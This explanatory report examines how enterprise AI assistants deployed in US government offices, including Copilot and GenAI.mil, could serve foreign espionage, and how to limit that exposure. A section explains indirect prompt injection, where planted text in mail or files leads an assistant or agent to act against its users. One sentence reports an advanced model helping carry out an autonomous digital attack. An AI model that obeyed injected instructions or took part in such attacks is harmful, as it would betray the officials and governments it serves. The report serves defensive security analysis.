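# Enterprise AI Assistants as Targets for State Espionage Against Government Networks

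## What an enterprise AI assistant can read in a government office

An enterprise AI assistant is a language-model product that an organisation licenses for its staff and connects to its own mail, files and calendars. Microsoft 365 Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise are two examples. An official types a question in ordinary language, and the assistant searches the organisation's records for relevant passages and uses them to write an answer. It can also summarise a meeting the official missed or draft a reply to a long message thread. Governments, like companies, buy these products because much office work consists of finding what colleagues have already written down.

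Foreign intelligence services spend much of their effort trying to read government mail and files from outside. The espionage risk of an enterprise assistant is that they will target a government's own assistant, together with the mail and files it can open. News reports on spies and AI often confuse this risk with two others. In many stories, hackers who work for a government use a chatbot to translate, write deceptive emails or fix their code. In others, hackers target an AI company for its models, research or customer records.

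AI companies can see hackers misusing their chatbots because the hackers are their customers, and some companies publish what they find. Evidence of a theft from an AI company appears, if at all, in that company's network. Misuse of a ministry's assistant is recorded in the ministry's own logs, which outsiders seldom see. Even many reports of hackers using chatbots therefore would not show that anyone has targeted a ministry's assistant, and a lack of reports about assistants would not show that nobody has. A single operation can also involve both kinds of misuse, if a spy uses a chatbot to prepare a break-in at a ministry and then questions the ministry's assistant.

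### One question, step by step

An official in a trade department might ask Copilot, "What did we agree with the ministry last week?" Copilot works inside the department's tenant, a separate space within Microsoft's shared cloud that holds the department's mailboxes, files, chats and calendars.

According to Microsoft, Copilot identifies an official by the account used to sign in, and it applies the sign-in rules that the department has set for its other office software, such as requiring a second proof of identity or banning unmanaged laptops. These rules can confirm that the right account is in use on an acceptable device, but not who is at the keyboard, so an intruder who has taken over an official's session can question Copilot as that official.

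The next step is retrieval, which Microsoft calls "grounding", in which the assistant searches the organisation's data for passages to give to the model with the user's question. Copilot queries Microsoft Graph, the interface through which software reaches the data in a tenant, for material that the official has permission to open. In this case it might find the meeting's transcript, a colleague's email from the morning after, and a draft memorandum in a shared folder. Copilot sends what it finds to the language model along with the question, and the model writes an answer with citations.

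The model's training teaches it language, but all its facts about the ministry come from the passages, so its answers are only as good as those passages. Microsoft warns that Copilot can give outdated answers when a user points it at an earlier version of a file. The company also promises not to train public models on its customers' data.

When an official asks the assistant a question, both the question and the answer go into the official's mailbox, where, as Microsoft explains, the department's investigators can search for and export them. The official can delete the history, but the department may have a retention policy that keeps a copy. The mailbox therefore holds not only the messages the official sent and received but also what the official privately wanted to find out, along with a digest of the answer.

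The other record is an entry in the audit log. According to Microsoft, the fields include the user, the time, the app, each file or message Copilot opened, whether Copilot read, created or changed the item, whether a policy blocked it, and whether the software detected a planted instruction in it. An investigator who suspects that a stranger has been using the account can see which documents the answers drew on. Microsoft says the default retention period is 180 days. A department that keeps the default and discovers an intrusion after eight months has already lost the entries for the first two months.

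### Whose permissions count

The assistant can open only what its user can open. This rule prevents a junior official from using Copilot to read the minister's mail, and it keeps Copilot from gaining access to the whole tenant just by working inside it.

The weakness is in the permissions. Oversharing leaves files open to more staff than need them, usually by accident. For example, someone shares a folder with the entire department to save time, or a project ends and its site stays open with no owner. This used to do little harm because hardly anyone knew where to look, but retrieval matches a question against everything the account may open, including documents the official has never seen. Microsoft therefore tells administrators to tighten sharing settings, make sure every site has a valid owner, clear out unused sites and look for content that too many people can reach.

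Departments can also mark a file or email with a sensitivity label, a software tag such as "Confidential". If the label applies encryption, Copilot returns the content only to users who have the rights to both view and extract it. A label without encryption does not keep the text out of Copilot's answers unless the department adds a rule that stops Copilot from processing files with that label. Copilot does show the label beside the answer, and in Word, PowerPoint and Outlook it copies the strictest label from the sources onto a new document. Copilot's answers exclude all emails that use S/MIME, an older standard for encrypting individual messages.

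Microsoft researchers Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that an assistant should use a passage only if everyone in the exchange has permission to read it, not just the person asking. For example, Alice might use an assistant to draft a reply to Bob. The assistant draws on files that Alice may open, but Bob may not have permission to read any of them. Officials who write to foreign counterparts are in Alice's position every day. The researchers say that filters and cleaned-up inputs catch only some leaks, whereas a permission check gives the same result every time.

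They apply the same reasoning to fine-tuning, in which an organisation continues a model's training on its own documents. The model then contains facts from those documents that file permissions no longer protect, so only staff who may open every document in the training set should get the model. A model for the whole organisation could therefore learn only from documents that everyone there may read, and adding more restricted documents would reduce the number of people who may use it. Microsoft has built a version of this rule into Copilot Tuning, its product for fine-tuning models on a customer's data.

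### Connectors, web search, memory and agents

A connector lets the assistant read from, or act in, another system, such as a database of case files. What Microsoft calls synced connectors copy the outside data into the tenant, where it stays, so Copilot does not query the other system for each question. File permissions still apply, but an intruder in the tenant may find records that were previously held only in the other system.

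Web search sends some information out of the office. When current information would improve an answer, Copilot writes a short query and sends it to Bing, which Microsoft runs separately from its office cloud and under different data terms. In an example Microsoft published in 2024, a user who is considering the acquisition of Fabrikam, an invented company, asks for a summary of its finances. Copilot sends Bing two queries, "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials", without the word "acquisition" or the user's documents. Microsoft also said that it detaches the query from the identities of the user and the organisation. The queries still contain the company's name, which may be the sensitive part for a ministry that is weighing sanctions against the company. Microsoft ships the version for GCC High, one of its US government clouds, with web search switched off, according to *Microsoft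 365 Copilot is now available in GCC-High* (elisabeth_jones, 2025).

Assistants also build up context over time. Copilot's paid licence includes Work IQ, a layer that uses mail, meetings and files to work out whom the official deals with, which current projects matter and how they are going. Microsoft turns it on by default, but users can switch it off at any time. With it on, Copilot can answer questions whose answers are not in any single file, such as what the official should do next.

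An agent is an assistant that carries out several steps by itself. It may create a file, change a record or query another service before the official sees any result, so a misled agent can take harmful actions as well as give bad answers. Because agents act by themselves, Microsoft's audit entries name the agent as well as the user. Microsoft also sends the prompts, responses and file references of Copilot Cowork, one of its agents, to the same audit log.

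### Prompt injection

The usual way to mislead either of them is prompt injection, which is text in a document, message or web page that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. The model receives the developer's instructions, the official's question and the retrieved passages as one stream of text, and nothing in its design reliably separates the instructions from the other material. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the assistant and only writes something that it later processes. This is a serious risk for an office that accepts email from the public. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the problem with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In that older attack, a website's database mistakes a visitor's input for a command, and programmers can prevent it by keeping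 commands and data apart. A language model only predicts the next piece of text, so David C thinks that prompt injection may never have an equivalent cure, and that organisations should limit the damage a misled system can do. The flag for planted instructions in Microsoft's log records only the attempts that the software recognised, so it may miss others.

### Unclassified, controlled and classified information

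The harm a misused assistant could do depends on what is in the tenant. Governments grade information by the damage its disclosure would cause. The United States classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret if disclosure would cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage, respectively, to national security. Everything else is unclassified, but some of it is controlled unclassified information (CUI), such as tax records and export-controlled technical data, which a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect. Other countries use different categories. The United Kingdom, for example, puts most of its routine business in a single category, OFFICIAL, below SECRET and TOP SECRET. People must follow the rules for each grade even when a file's sensitivity label, which is a software setting, is wrong or missing.

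Travel plans, staff lists, early drafts, notes on who disagreed with whom, and the date by which a minister needs a decision are often unclassified but not public, and a foreign intelligence service would like to have all of them. A paper from the National Intelligence University (2024), a US government college for intelligence officers, is one example. It dates from 2019 and is marked "unclassified, for official use only". The public got it in 2024 through a freedom-of-information request, and officials still withheld some details. It contains a frank admission that senior policymakers struggled to understand what the intelligence agencies meant, and a footnote that gives the title and date of a report with an overall grade of Secret. A foreign service would have had some use for both in 2019.

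### State actors and attribution

The policymakers struggled with the language analysts use to express doubt, and published claims about state actors rely on the same language. A state actor is a hacking group that works for a government or takes direction from one. Attribution is the judgement of who carried out an intrusion. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin, 2016) separates three meanings of the word: identifying the machine behind an attack, the person who operated it, or the party ultimately responsible. Analysts draw on technical traces, human sources, intercepted communications, history and geopolitics. Naming the responsible party also raises legal and political questions that forensic work cannot settle.

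Analysts then attach a level of confidence. Sophos, a security company, reserves high confidence for judgements based on sound reasoning and consistent, good-quality reporting from several sources, with few gaps and little sign of deception, though it says these judgements can still be wrong. Moderate confidence means the information is credible and plausible but lacks the quality or corroboration for a higher grade. Low confidence means the information is fragmentary or the sources are doubtful, so the judgement is closer to a lead than a finding.

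*ICD 203*, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's standard for US analysts, distinguishes likelihood, which describes the event, from confidence, which describes the evidence and logic behind the judgement. An analyst may think that a certain group probably broke into a ministry but have only moderate confidence in that estimate because it rests on a single source. The National Intelligence University paper reports that most US agencies agreed on the three confidence levels but disagreed on the criteria for them, and that analysts seemed to settle on "moderate" for most of their products. "Moderate confidence" may therefore reflect different amounts of evidence when it comes from a government agency than when it comes from a security company.

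Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a German think tank, studied how governments publicly attribute cyber operations and reported in October 2023 that they stated a confidence level or likelihood in only a few instances. Some governments published technical evidence. When a government gives neither evidence nor a statement of its confidence, readers have little to go on except its reputation.

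## Which governments use commercial assistants, and on which networks

Readers can work out from public sources which parts of the United States government have a commercial assistant and what grade of information staff may put into it. Suppliers announce when a product opens to government customers, the agency that negotiates prices publishes its agreements, and officials quote user numbers at conferences. Civilian agencies, the House of Representatives and the armed forces all have commercial assistants on their unclassified networks. The Pentagon also runs commercial models on classified networks, and the CIA plans to give its analysts AI "coworkers".

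### Microsoft's three government clouds

American public bodies can keep their Microsoft mail and files in one of three clouds separate from the commercial one. From least to most restricted, these are the Government Community Cloud (GCC), GCC High and the Department of Defense (DoD) cloud. Microsoft distinguishes data residency, meaning where data is stored, from data sovereignty, meaning the legal, technical and staffing controls over who can access it. All three clouds store data in the United States, but GCC High and the DoD cloud have more of these controls.

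| Cloud | Who it serves | Information it is meant for | Copilot available from | Copilot connectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC | Federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, contractors | Government data other than export-controlled arms data, defence contractors' CUI and Defense Department mission data | December 2024 | By April 2026 |
| GCC High | Defence agencies, contractors and other eligible bodies | CUI, including export-controlled data | December 2025 | By April 2026 |
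| DoD | The Defense Department and its mission partners | Data up to Impact Level 5, the department's highest grade for unclassified data in a cloud service | August 2025 | By July 2026 |

According to Microsoft's *Office 365 GCC High and DoD*, the company's staff have no standing access to customer data in those two clouds. Staff who want temporary access must first prove US citizenship and pass checks on employment history and criminal records, including a fingerprint search of FBI databases. For the DoD cloud, they also need a government background investigation. These rules make it harder for a foreign service to place or recruit someone inside Microsoft, but do not protect against stolen sessions.

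The support desk lies outside the accredited part of the service, so Microsoft asks customers not to share controlled information with a support agent until they have confirmed that the agent is authorised to see it. In GCC High, users can share files only with other organisations in the same cloud. This limits who can open a carelessly shared link, but it does not prevent oversharing inside a department.

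### Copilot in each cloud

Copilot came to GCC first, on 13 December 2024. Narloch (2024) explained in *Microsoft 365 Copilot GCC generally available starting December 13th* that it would draw on any shared sites, personal files, mail and chats the user could open in SharePoint, OneDrive, Outlook and Teams. GCC's commitments cover FBI rules for criminal justice information and IRS rules for taxpayer records, so police forces and revenue offices can be among its customers. Microsoft turned web search off at launch to keep sensitive information from leaving the cloud, and administrators could not turn it on until later. According to Neowin's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat now rolling out to Government Community Cloud*, search was again off by default when Microsoft brought its free Copilot Chat to GCC, though tenants that had already enabled the policy kept their setting.

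Customers may get a product later than its launch date. In the comments under Narloch's post, one GCC customer wrote in May 2025 that staff still saw "coming soon" in place of the free version, and another had heard the same from two nearby cities. The first customer then bought ten full licences and had Copilot working within minutes.

The DoD cloud was next, in August 2025, ahead of the less restricted GCC High. *New AI capabilities available for Government environments* (Carlson, 2025) listed a chat with access to work data, files and meetings, along with help in Outlook and Teams. Web search stayed off unless an administrator enabled it. Carlson also noted that agent functions were not yet available there, but the feature list included SharePoint agents, which work from one site or set of documents, so it is unclear what a Pentagon user could build. GCC customers got a tool for making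 agents without writing code. Staff describe the job in ordinary language, and the agent can draw on SharePoint, Teams, Outlook, the web and outside systems, once the department's administrators have enabled agents.

GCC High followed on 1 December 2025. In that announcement, elisabeth_jones wrote that turning on web search "where appropriate" would improve Copilot's answers. Web search is off by default as a safeguard, but better answers give every agency a continuing reason to turn it on.

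Four months later, the same Microsoft employee described a much more active product in *Continuing our momentum* (Jones, 2026). Microsoft was starting to roll out Researcher in GCC, an agent that gathers material from many work files over several steps and writes it up. Analyst, which looks for patterns in data, was available in all three clouds. Staff in GCC and GCC High could build agents and share them with colleagues, and connectors to outside databases were available in both. By July 2026 connectors had reached the DoD cloud too, according to Microsoft's *Copilot connectors are available for U.S. Department of Defense environment* (2026). Within eleven months, the Pentagon's Copilot could read systems well beyond the office software it started with, if administrators chose to link them.

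### Price deals and civilian use

Low prices removed one obstacle to wide use. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other federal agencies, negotiates one set of terms for the whole government through a programme called OneGov. In August 2025 GSA (2025) announced that agencies could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency, so they had no financial reason to limit the number of users.

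Microsoft's agreement came the following month. Agencies could join until September 2026 and keep the discounts on certain products for up to 36 months, according to GSA (2025). Nextgov/FCW's *Microsoft makes Copilot available to secure cloud customers* reports that federal customers in GCC High with a Microsoft G5 licence could also use Copilot at no extra charge for up to a year. An agency that started on launch day would have had to decide by December 2026 whether to begin paying.

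The $1 price for ChatGPT ended in September 2026. Under the replacement deal, agencies pay half the usual rate for what they use, with no platform fee or minimum spend (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). State, local and tribal governments can also join. OpenAI counted more than 1 million government employees with access to ChatGPT under the earlier agreements, and it expects the new one to give access to about 23 million people. The second figure is the number of people eligible, which is far higher than the number who will log in. OneGov deals for Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude were due to expire on the same day as the old ChatGPT deal, and as of 10 September GSA had not announced a renewal of either.

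The models behind the product change faster than the contracts for it. In August 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.6 available to agencies through a version of ChatGPT Enterprise with FedRAMP authorisation, the government's standard security approval for cloud services. Kelley (2026) noted in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that this was weeks after one of the company's advanced models had helped carry out an autonomous digital attack.

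Trial results are sparser than sales figures. When OpenAI announced its federal offer, it cited a Pennsylvania pilot in which state employees saved an average of about 95 minutes a day on routine tasks, and a 12-week pilot with North Carolina's Department of State Treasurer in which 85% of participants reported a positive experience. OpenAI chose these results to promote its product, and neither measures which records the assistant could open.

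In September 2025 the US House of Representatives announced that members and staff would get the Copilot chatbot, which technical staff had been testing since June. According to Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025), only a limited number of staff in each office would get the full version, which can connect to their email and OneDrive files. The House planned to make as many as 6,000 of these licences available for a year and was also evaluating ChatGPT Enterprise and other products, according to PYMNTS's *US House to Offer Microsoft Copilot to Members and Staffers*. The full version would be more useful to a spy because it can search a staff member's mailbox, while the basic chatbot holds what that person types or pastes into it.

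### GenAI.mil

The largest American deployment is at the Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War. On 9 December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini for Government (War Department, 2025). Staff may use it for controlled unclassified information at Impact Level 5. According to *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025), only people who have a common access card, the military's identity card, and are on the department's nonclassified network can open the site. An intruder would therefore need a foothold on that network or control of a cardholder's session. The launch alarmed some employees, who wondered whether the pop-up inviting them to try the tool was a cybersecurity test.

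OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Gemini in the Pentagon's enterprise generative AI portal on 31 August 2026. Vincent (2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*) reported that the ChatGPT version offers chat, files, projects and custom assistants for repeated jobs such as filling in travel forms. This version keeps its data inside the Pentagon's environment and does not use it for training, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*).

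Officials have given many user numbers for GenAI.mil, and they do not all measure the same thing:

- Two months after launch the count of unique users had passed one million, according to the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*.
- In May 2026 the figure was 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026).
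- In June the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, spoke of 1.5 million people "using AI every day", as DefenseScoop (2026) reported.
- On 22 September James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, put the number who had ever used it at 1.7 million out of 3 million personnel, with about half a million who used generative AI nearly every day. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, covered the speech.
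- Two days later came a report of more than 2 million users in a single week, in Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

Mazol's estimate of daily users is a third of Michael's, so Michael was probably describing everyone who had tried the tool. The May figures also suggest that most people used it lightly, since 57 million prompts among 1.3 million users is about 44 each over more than five months, or roughly two a week. Mazol's 1.7 million matches the department's 31 August figure and may have been out of date when he used it. Even on a cautious reading, use has risen steeply from the roughly 80,000 generative AI users Mazol recalled in the whole department at the start of the second Trump administration.

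According to CDO Magazine, GenAI.mil works from documents the user uploads and keeps a history of each person's chats. In June 2026 the Department of War began adding data from GAMECHANGER, its search engine for policy documents. A GenAI.mil account is therefore likely to hold a narrower set of material than a Copilot account in the DoD cloud, where the assistant can search the user's mail and meetings without an upload. The narrower set may still be revealing, because the user chose each document for a current task.

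The two systems both handle CUI for the same department, but they initially took opposite approaches to web search. Microsoft turned it off by default in the DoD cloud, while the War Department advertised Gemini's link to Google Search as a way to make answers more reliable.

Accounts differ on whether defence staff can build agents in GenAI.mil. A senior defence official said in April 2026 that staff had used it to create 100,000 agents, and the department later wrote of "hundreds of thousands". In September, an official who asked for anonymity complained, "I can't build agents. I can't have GenAI.mil inside my inbox." Vincent (2026) quoted the remark in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, which includes a photograph of sailors learning to build agents in July. The official also complained that GenAI.mil had no programming interface for other software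 to call. One plausible explanation is that most of the department's agents are saved instructions and files inside the portal, while the official wanted software that acts in other systems. Another is that some commands have features that others lack. Agents of the first sort expose much less than agents that can send mail, and the department's totals do not separate the two.

### Classified networks

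Commercial models are no longer confined to unclassified work. On 1 May 2026 the Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies (SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle) to put their technology on its classified networks, at Impact Levels 6 and 7. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, quotes the stated purposes, such as to "streamline data synthesis" and to support decisions in complex operations. The letter also discusses how much the department tells Congress and the public about its use of the tools.

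Mazol told the September conference that the department planned to extend the most advanced models from its controlled unclassified network to SIPR, which carries Secret information, to JWICS, which carries Top Secret information, and to Special Access Programs, which restrict access further. Some models were already running on classified systems. Vincent reported Michael's estimate that about 90% of the military's classified systems had moved from Anthropic's models to those of other companies by 10 September, and that Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that soldiers use in operations, had switched months earlier.

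The move followed a contract dispute. Anthropic wanted terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on being able to use them for "all lawful purposes". The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal district judge ruled the designation illegal in August, and a second case was still before an appeals court in September. Michael concluded more generally that the Pentagon had been wrong to depend on a single supplier. Having several suppliers protects it if one withdraws suddenly or its model falls behind, but also gives a foreign intelligence service more companies to study. Classified networks, however, are much harder to reach than the office systems where most staff use these tools.

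### The intelligence agencies

The CIA built Osiris, the best-known assistant in US intelligence, which handles open-source material, meaning information that anyone can obtain or buy. By May 2024, thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using it, according to *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024). It writes annotated summaries, and analysts can ask its chatbot follow-up questions. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, told Bajak that Osiris used several models from commercial companies he would not name. He also declined to say whether the agency was using generative AI for anything major on classified networks.

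Jennifer Ewbank, the CIA's deputy director for digital innovation until early 2024, stresses in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that Osiris does not produce finished analysis. It helps specialists get through a mass of material, and the chatbot is useful for questioning assumptions or trying out alternative scenarios. The sources behind Osiris are public or for sale, so the material itself would be of little interest to a foreign service. However, a run of analysts' queries about one port or company can reveal what the agencies are watching.

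The CIA plans to put AI coworkers inside its analytic platforms, according to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, which covered a speech by the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, on 9 April 2026. The coworkers would help to draft key judgements, edit for clarity and check drafts against the agency's standards, while people stayed in the process. Ellis said the CIA had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. Ellis did not name a network or supplier for the coworkers. Unlike Osiris, which was designed to work without secret material, tools that help to write key judgements would need access to those judgements and often to the secret reporting behind them.

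### What the records leave out

Nearly all these figures are American. The three government clouds serve US customers, and Microsoft notes that Copilot is not available in government clouds outside the United States. A foreign ministry that wants it would have to use the commercial service, with whatever limits the ministry sets for itself. Other governments are also interested. Neowin, for instance, mentions a UK government study as evidence of what AI could do in public offices. But American licence numbers don't show how many British or Japanese officials have an assistant, or how much of their mail it can search.

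In the United States, purchase records show who bought a product, when it became available and which grade of data it may hold, but not how it is configured. Microsoft leaves customers responsible for configuring Copilot to meet their own obligations, so two agencies in the same cloud can run very different systems. One may have turned on web search, linked its case files through a connector and left hundreds of old sites open to all staff, while the other may have done none of this.

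The anonymous official's complaint about the inbox is valuable because people who use these assistants in government rarely say publicly what the assistants cannot open. Agencies have a good reason to keep quiet, since a list of connected systems and enabled features would help an intruder decide whose account to steal. Their silence therefore does not show whether they have configured the assistants carefully.

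## Why gathered context is worth more to a spy than single documents

Most AI assistants that governments have given their staff run on unclassified networks, where no single file should be able to damage national security if officials have classified it correctly. A foreign intelligence service would still want to read these files, because many harmless files together can reveal something that none reveals alone. American classification rules account for this effect, and spies were teaching it to their successors long before offices had AI assistants.

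### When unclassified items add up to a secret

President Barack Obama set the current American classification rules in *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification across the government, still described the order as the source of the rules in 2026, in *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions*. To classify something, an authorised official must judge that disclosing it could reasonably cause damage to national security, and be able to identify or describe that damage. If there is significant doubt, the information stays unclassified.

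One clause lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that meets the usual standard for classification and that the individual items do not reveal. Suppose a budget table gives the delivery month of a new radar, a travel booking sends the radar's engineers to an island that month, and a building contract orders a concrete platform there. No single record shows where the radar is going, but someone with all three can work it out.

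Defence officials apply the clause through the Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025). Combining items can also raise their classification level, so several Confidential facts may together be Secret. Under the manual, officials should not classify a compilation merely because it puts a lot of information in one place, so size alone would not make a mailbox of 50,000 unclassified messages secret. They must be able to describe the damage, and the combination must reveal something new, so that "the whole is greater than the sum of the parts".

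Under the manual, officials are supposed to make these decisions ahead of time and record them in a security classification guide, which lists which facts about a programme are classified and at what level. That works when staff compile a known kind of document, such as a test schedule. But an assistant makes a new compilation whenever someone asks it a question, and no guide can list them all in advance. Copilot copies the strictest label from its sources, so an answer drawn entirely from unclassified sources is labelled unclassified. The official who reads the answer has to notice when it reveals more than its sources did.

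Even an unclassified guide is not for public release, and officials may protect it as CUI, because a collection of unclassified facts can show an outsider which information is critical. The manual also encourages the department's analysts to produce intelligence at the lowest classification they can, since unclassified data is enough for many missions. A foreign service with access to the department's unclassified files could reasonably expect them to be enough for many of its own missions.

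### The mosaic and its critics

Items of little or no use to the person who holds them can become significant when combined, because the combination shows how they relate to one another. Intelligence officers call this the mosaic theory. David Pozen's *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005) defines the theory this way and traces its history.

*Sources and Techniques of Obtaining National Defense Science and Technology Intelligence* (Huo and Wang, 1991), a textbook for Chinese collectors of military technology, teaches the same lesson. A December 2000 news report, archived on the Information Security News mailing list, describes Huo and Wang as teachers who had been spies for thirty years. They advised collectors to pick through public material, "accumulating information a drop at a time", until the outlines of a secret appeared, and thought this worked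 particularly well against Western countries. They also repeated a foreign estimate that at least 80% of intelligence can come from public sources. The estimate is too vague to rely on, and the book is 35 years old, but it is still good evidence that a foreign service took the method seriously. Huo and Wang were writing about public material, but a government tenant also holds drafts, calendars and internal arguments that officials never publish.

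In American courts, the theory has mostly been used to justify secrecy. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but an agency can withhold a harmless-looking record on the grounds that a foreign reader might combine it with others. According to an article in Just Security, the government has increasingly used this argument since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Pozen considers the theory "essentially valid" but objects that agencies apply it in ways nobody can disprove, and he wants judges to examine such claims more closely. Charles Davis, a former director of the National Freedom of Information Coalition, told Defense Media Network that the theory is so ambiguous that it can justify withholding almost anything. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, writes that the theory is uncontroversial as a statement about the world, but that people usually offer it as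 an argument for doing something.

The same caution should apply to claims about AI assistants, because "an assistant could combine anything" is as hard to disprove as "a foreign reader could combine anything". But while a court in a records case has to imagine what other pieces an unknown reader may hold, a department can examine the pieces in its own tenant, where they are all in one place. Its security staff can ask which particular facts an ordinary account could put together and what damage would follow, which is the test the executive order sets.

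Heuer (1999) makes a different criticism in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles he wrote inside the CIA for its analysts. He doubts that analysts build up a picture from pieces at all. In the chapter *Do You Really Need More Information?*, he argues that they usually form a picture first and then choose pieces to fit it, and that many pieces would fit several pictures. In an experiment he describes, eight experienced horse-race handicappers predicted the results of 40 past races, with the horses and races disguised. Each handicapper predicted every race four times, using the 5, 10, 20 and then 40 facts about each horse that he had picked as most useful. Average accuracy stayed the same, with three handicappers getting worse, two improving and three not changing, but all eight became steadily more confident. Eight people is a small sample, though 32 psychologists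 who judged a patient's personality from a growing case file showed much the same pattern.

More information does help with some questions. Heuer contrasts data-driven analysis, where analysts agree on the method and need only accurate facts, with conceptually driven analysis, where the answer depends on the analyst's idea of how things work. Judging whether a military division is ready for combat is his example of data-driven analysis. Much of what a government tenant could reveal answers data-driven questions, such as which office leads on a negotiation, who is travelling and when a decision is due. Predicting a minister's eventual choice is conceptually driven, and more files might only make a spy more certain of a wrong guess.

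Heuer prefers to compare analysis with medical diagnosis, in which a doctor considers several possible illnesses and orders tests to tell them apart. His argument therefore counts against hoarding documents but in favour of being able to search them for a particular fact, as an enterprise assistant allows.

### What an assistant might add

A thief who takes over an official's account already has the official's mail and files. The assistant might add four things.

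An enterprise AI assistant can search mail, files, meetings and any connected systems at once. Without it, an outsider would have to search each one separately and know how the office names and stores its work.

An AI assistant also writes summaries, which can help an outsider who does not know the abbreviations or the history of a dispute. Mulligan (2026), a RAND researcher and former CIA officer, warns in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that an officer who has not been briefed on a technical subject may come across something valuable and fail to recognise it. A plain summary makes that mistake less likely. Summarising can also create new material. If a department starts transcribing meetings so that staff can catch up on them, it will have a full text of conversations that used to leave only short minutes.

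The third addition is a record of what officials ask about. It resembles an informal classification guide, since it shows which subjects matter and, from the timing, when they began to matter. In Heuer's terms, a spy may learn from the record how officials themselves think about a problem, which is scarcer and more useful than further detail.

Finally, an assistant may work out ties between people and projects, as Copilot's Work IQ does. These are the associations and relationships that the executive order addresses. A patient reader could infer many of them from a mailbox, but the software has already identified some.

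### Does it add anything to a stolen account?

The assistant works within its user's permissions, so it gives a thief access to almost no additional documents. Its value to a spy would therefore have to come from speed, breadth and the new records it creates.

A person who spent two minutes on each of 40,000 files would need about 33 working weeks to look at them all. An intruder who expects to lose access within days does not have that time, but an assistant can find a relevant passage among the files in seconds.

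An intruder can also copy a ministry's files and sort them elsewhere. Mulligan points out that AI can quickly and automatically mine masses of data, nearly all of it innocuous, a task that once took so much labour that it was close to impossible. He is writing about security services that track foreign spies through cameras and microphones, but the reasoning applies equally to stolen mail. AI companies have reported state-linked hackers who used models to sort what they stole. An intelligence service that works on its own copy has no deadline and leaves no further trace in the ministry's logs. The ministry's assistant therefore saves the most time for a spy who cannot take a copy, for instance because access is brief or the ministry would notice a large download.

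Wrong answers from the assistant also make gathered context less valuable. The assistant may rely on an old draft or miss the one email that reversed a decision. An official who was at the meeting would often spot the mistake, but a foreign reader wasn't there and can't check the answer against memory. Citations help, but checking them uses up some of the time saved. Heuer's example of the handicappers suggests that a spy may also trust a fluent answer more because it draws on a dozen documents, even when it is no more accurate.

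A department that finds the intrusion and reads Copilot's audit entries before they expire can reconstruct which pieces of information the intruder saw together. After a compromise of classified information, the Department of Defense requires the responsible officials to assess the damage and consider countermeasures, such as changing plans or operating procedures. A list of files, grouped by question, would be a good start for the same work on unclassified material. After a bulk theft, by contrast, the department has to assume that the thief will eventually make every possible connection among the stolen files.

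The official's question history is the strongest reason to think that the assistant gives a spy something beyond access to the account, because its value does not depend on speed. The history exists only because the official used the assistant, and an intruder who controls the account can read it without asking the assistant anything. It would be useful both to an intelligence service that copies a whole mailbox and to one that has ten minutes in a session. Its value depends on what the official asks. Requests for help with wording reveal little, but questions about the same sanctions list every morning for two weeks reveal a good deal.

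### A worked example: 300 files and 40,000

The figures in this example are invented, though security companies that scan real tenants publish counts of overshared files. An official in a trade ministry opened 300 files last year, but the official's account can open 40,000. The ministry sorts those 40,000 files by location, closes the sites of three finished projects that were still open to all staff, and restricts another directorate's working files to that directorate. The official keeps access to the 20 files from those places that the job required.

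| Location | Files the account could open | Files opened last year | Files the account can open after the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The official's own files and team site | 2,000 | 230 | 2,000 |
| Ministry-wide library of guidance and templates | 6,000 | 50 | 6,000 |
| Another directorate's working files | 8,000 | 15 | 15 |
| Three finished projects | 24,000 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 40,000 | 300 | 8,020 |

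The exposure is 40,000 before the changes and 8,020 after. The 300 reflects the official's habits, which limit neither an intruder nor the assistant. Before the changes, a ministry that judged its risk by the 300 would underestimate it by a factor of more than 130.

The smaller number is still a rough guide to need. For classified information, the Department of Defense's *DoDM 5200.01-V1* (2012) requires a clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a valid "need to know" for an authorised task. Access to ordinary unclassified files seldom requires such a test, but the ministry can use the gap between 300 and 40,000 to decide where to apply one. It should not cut access to 300, because next year's work will require files that nobody needed last year.

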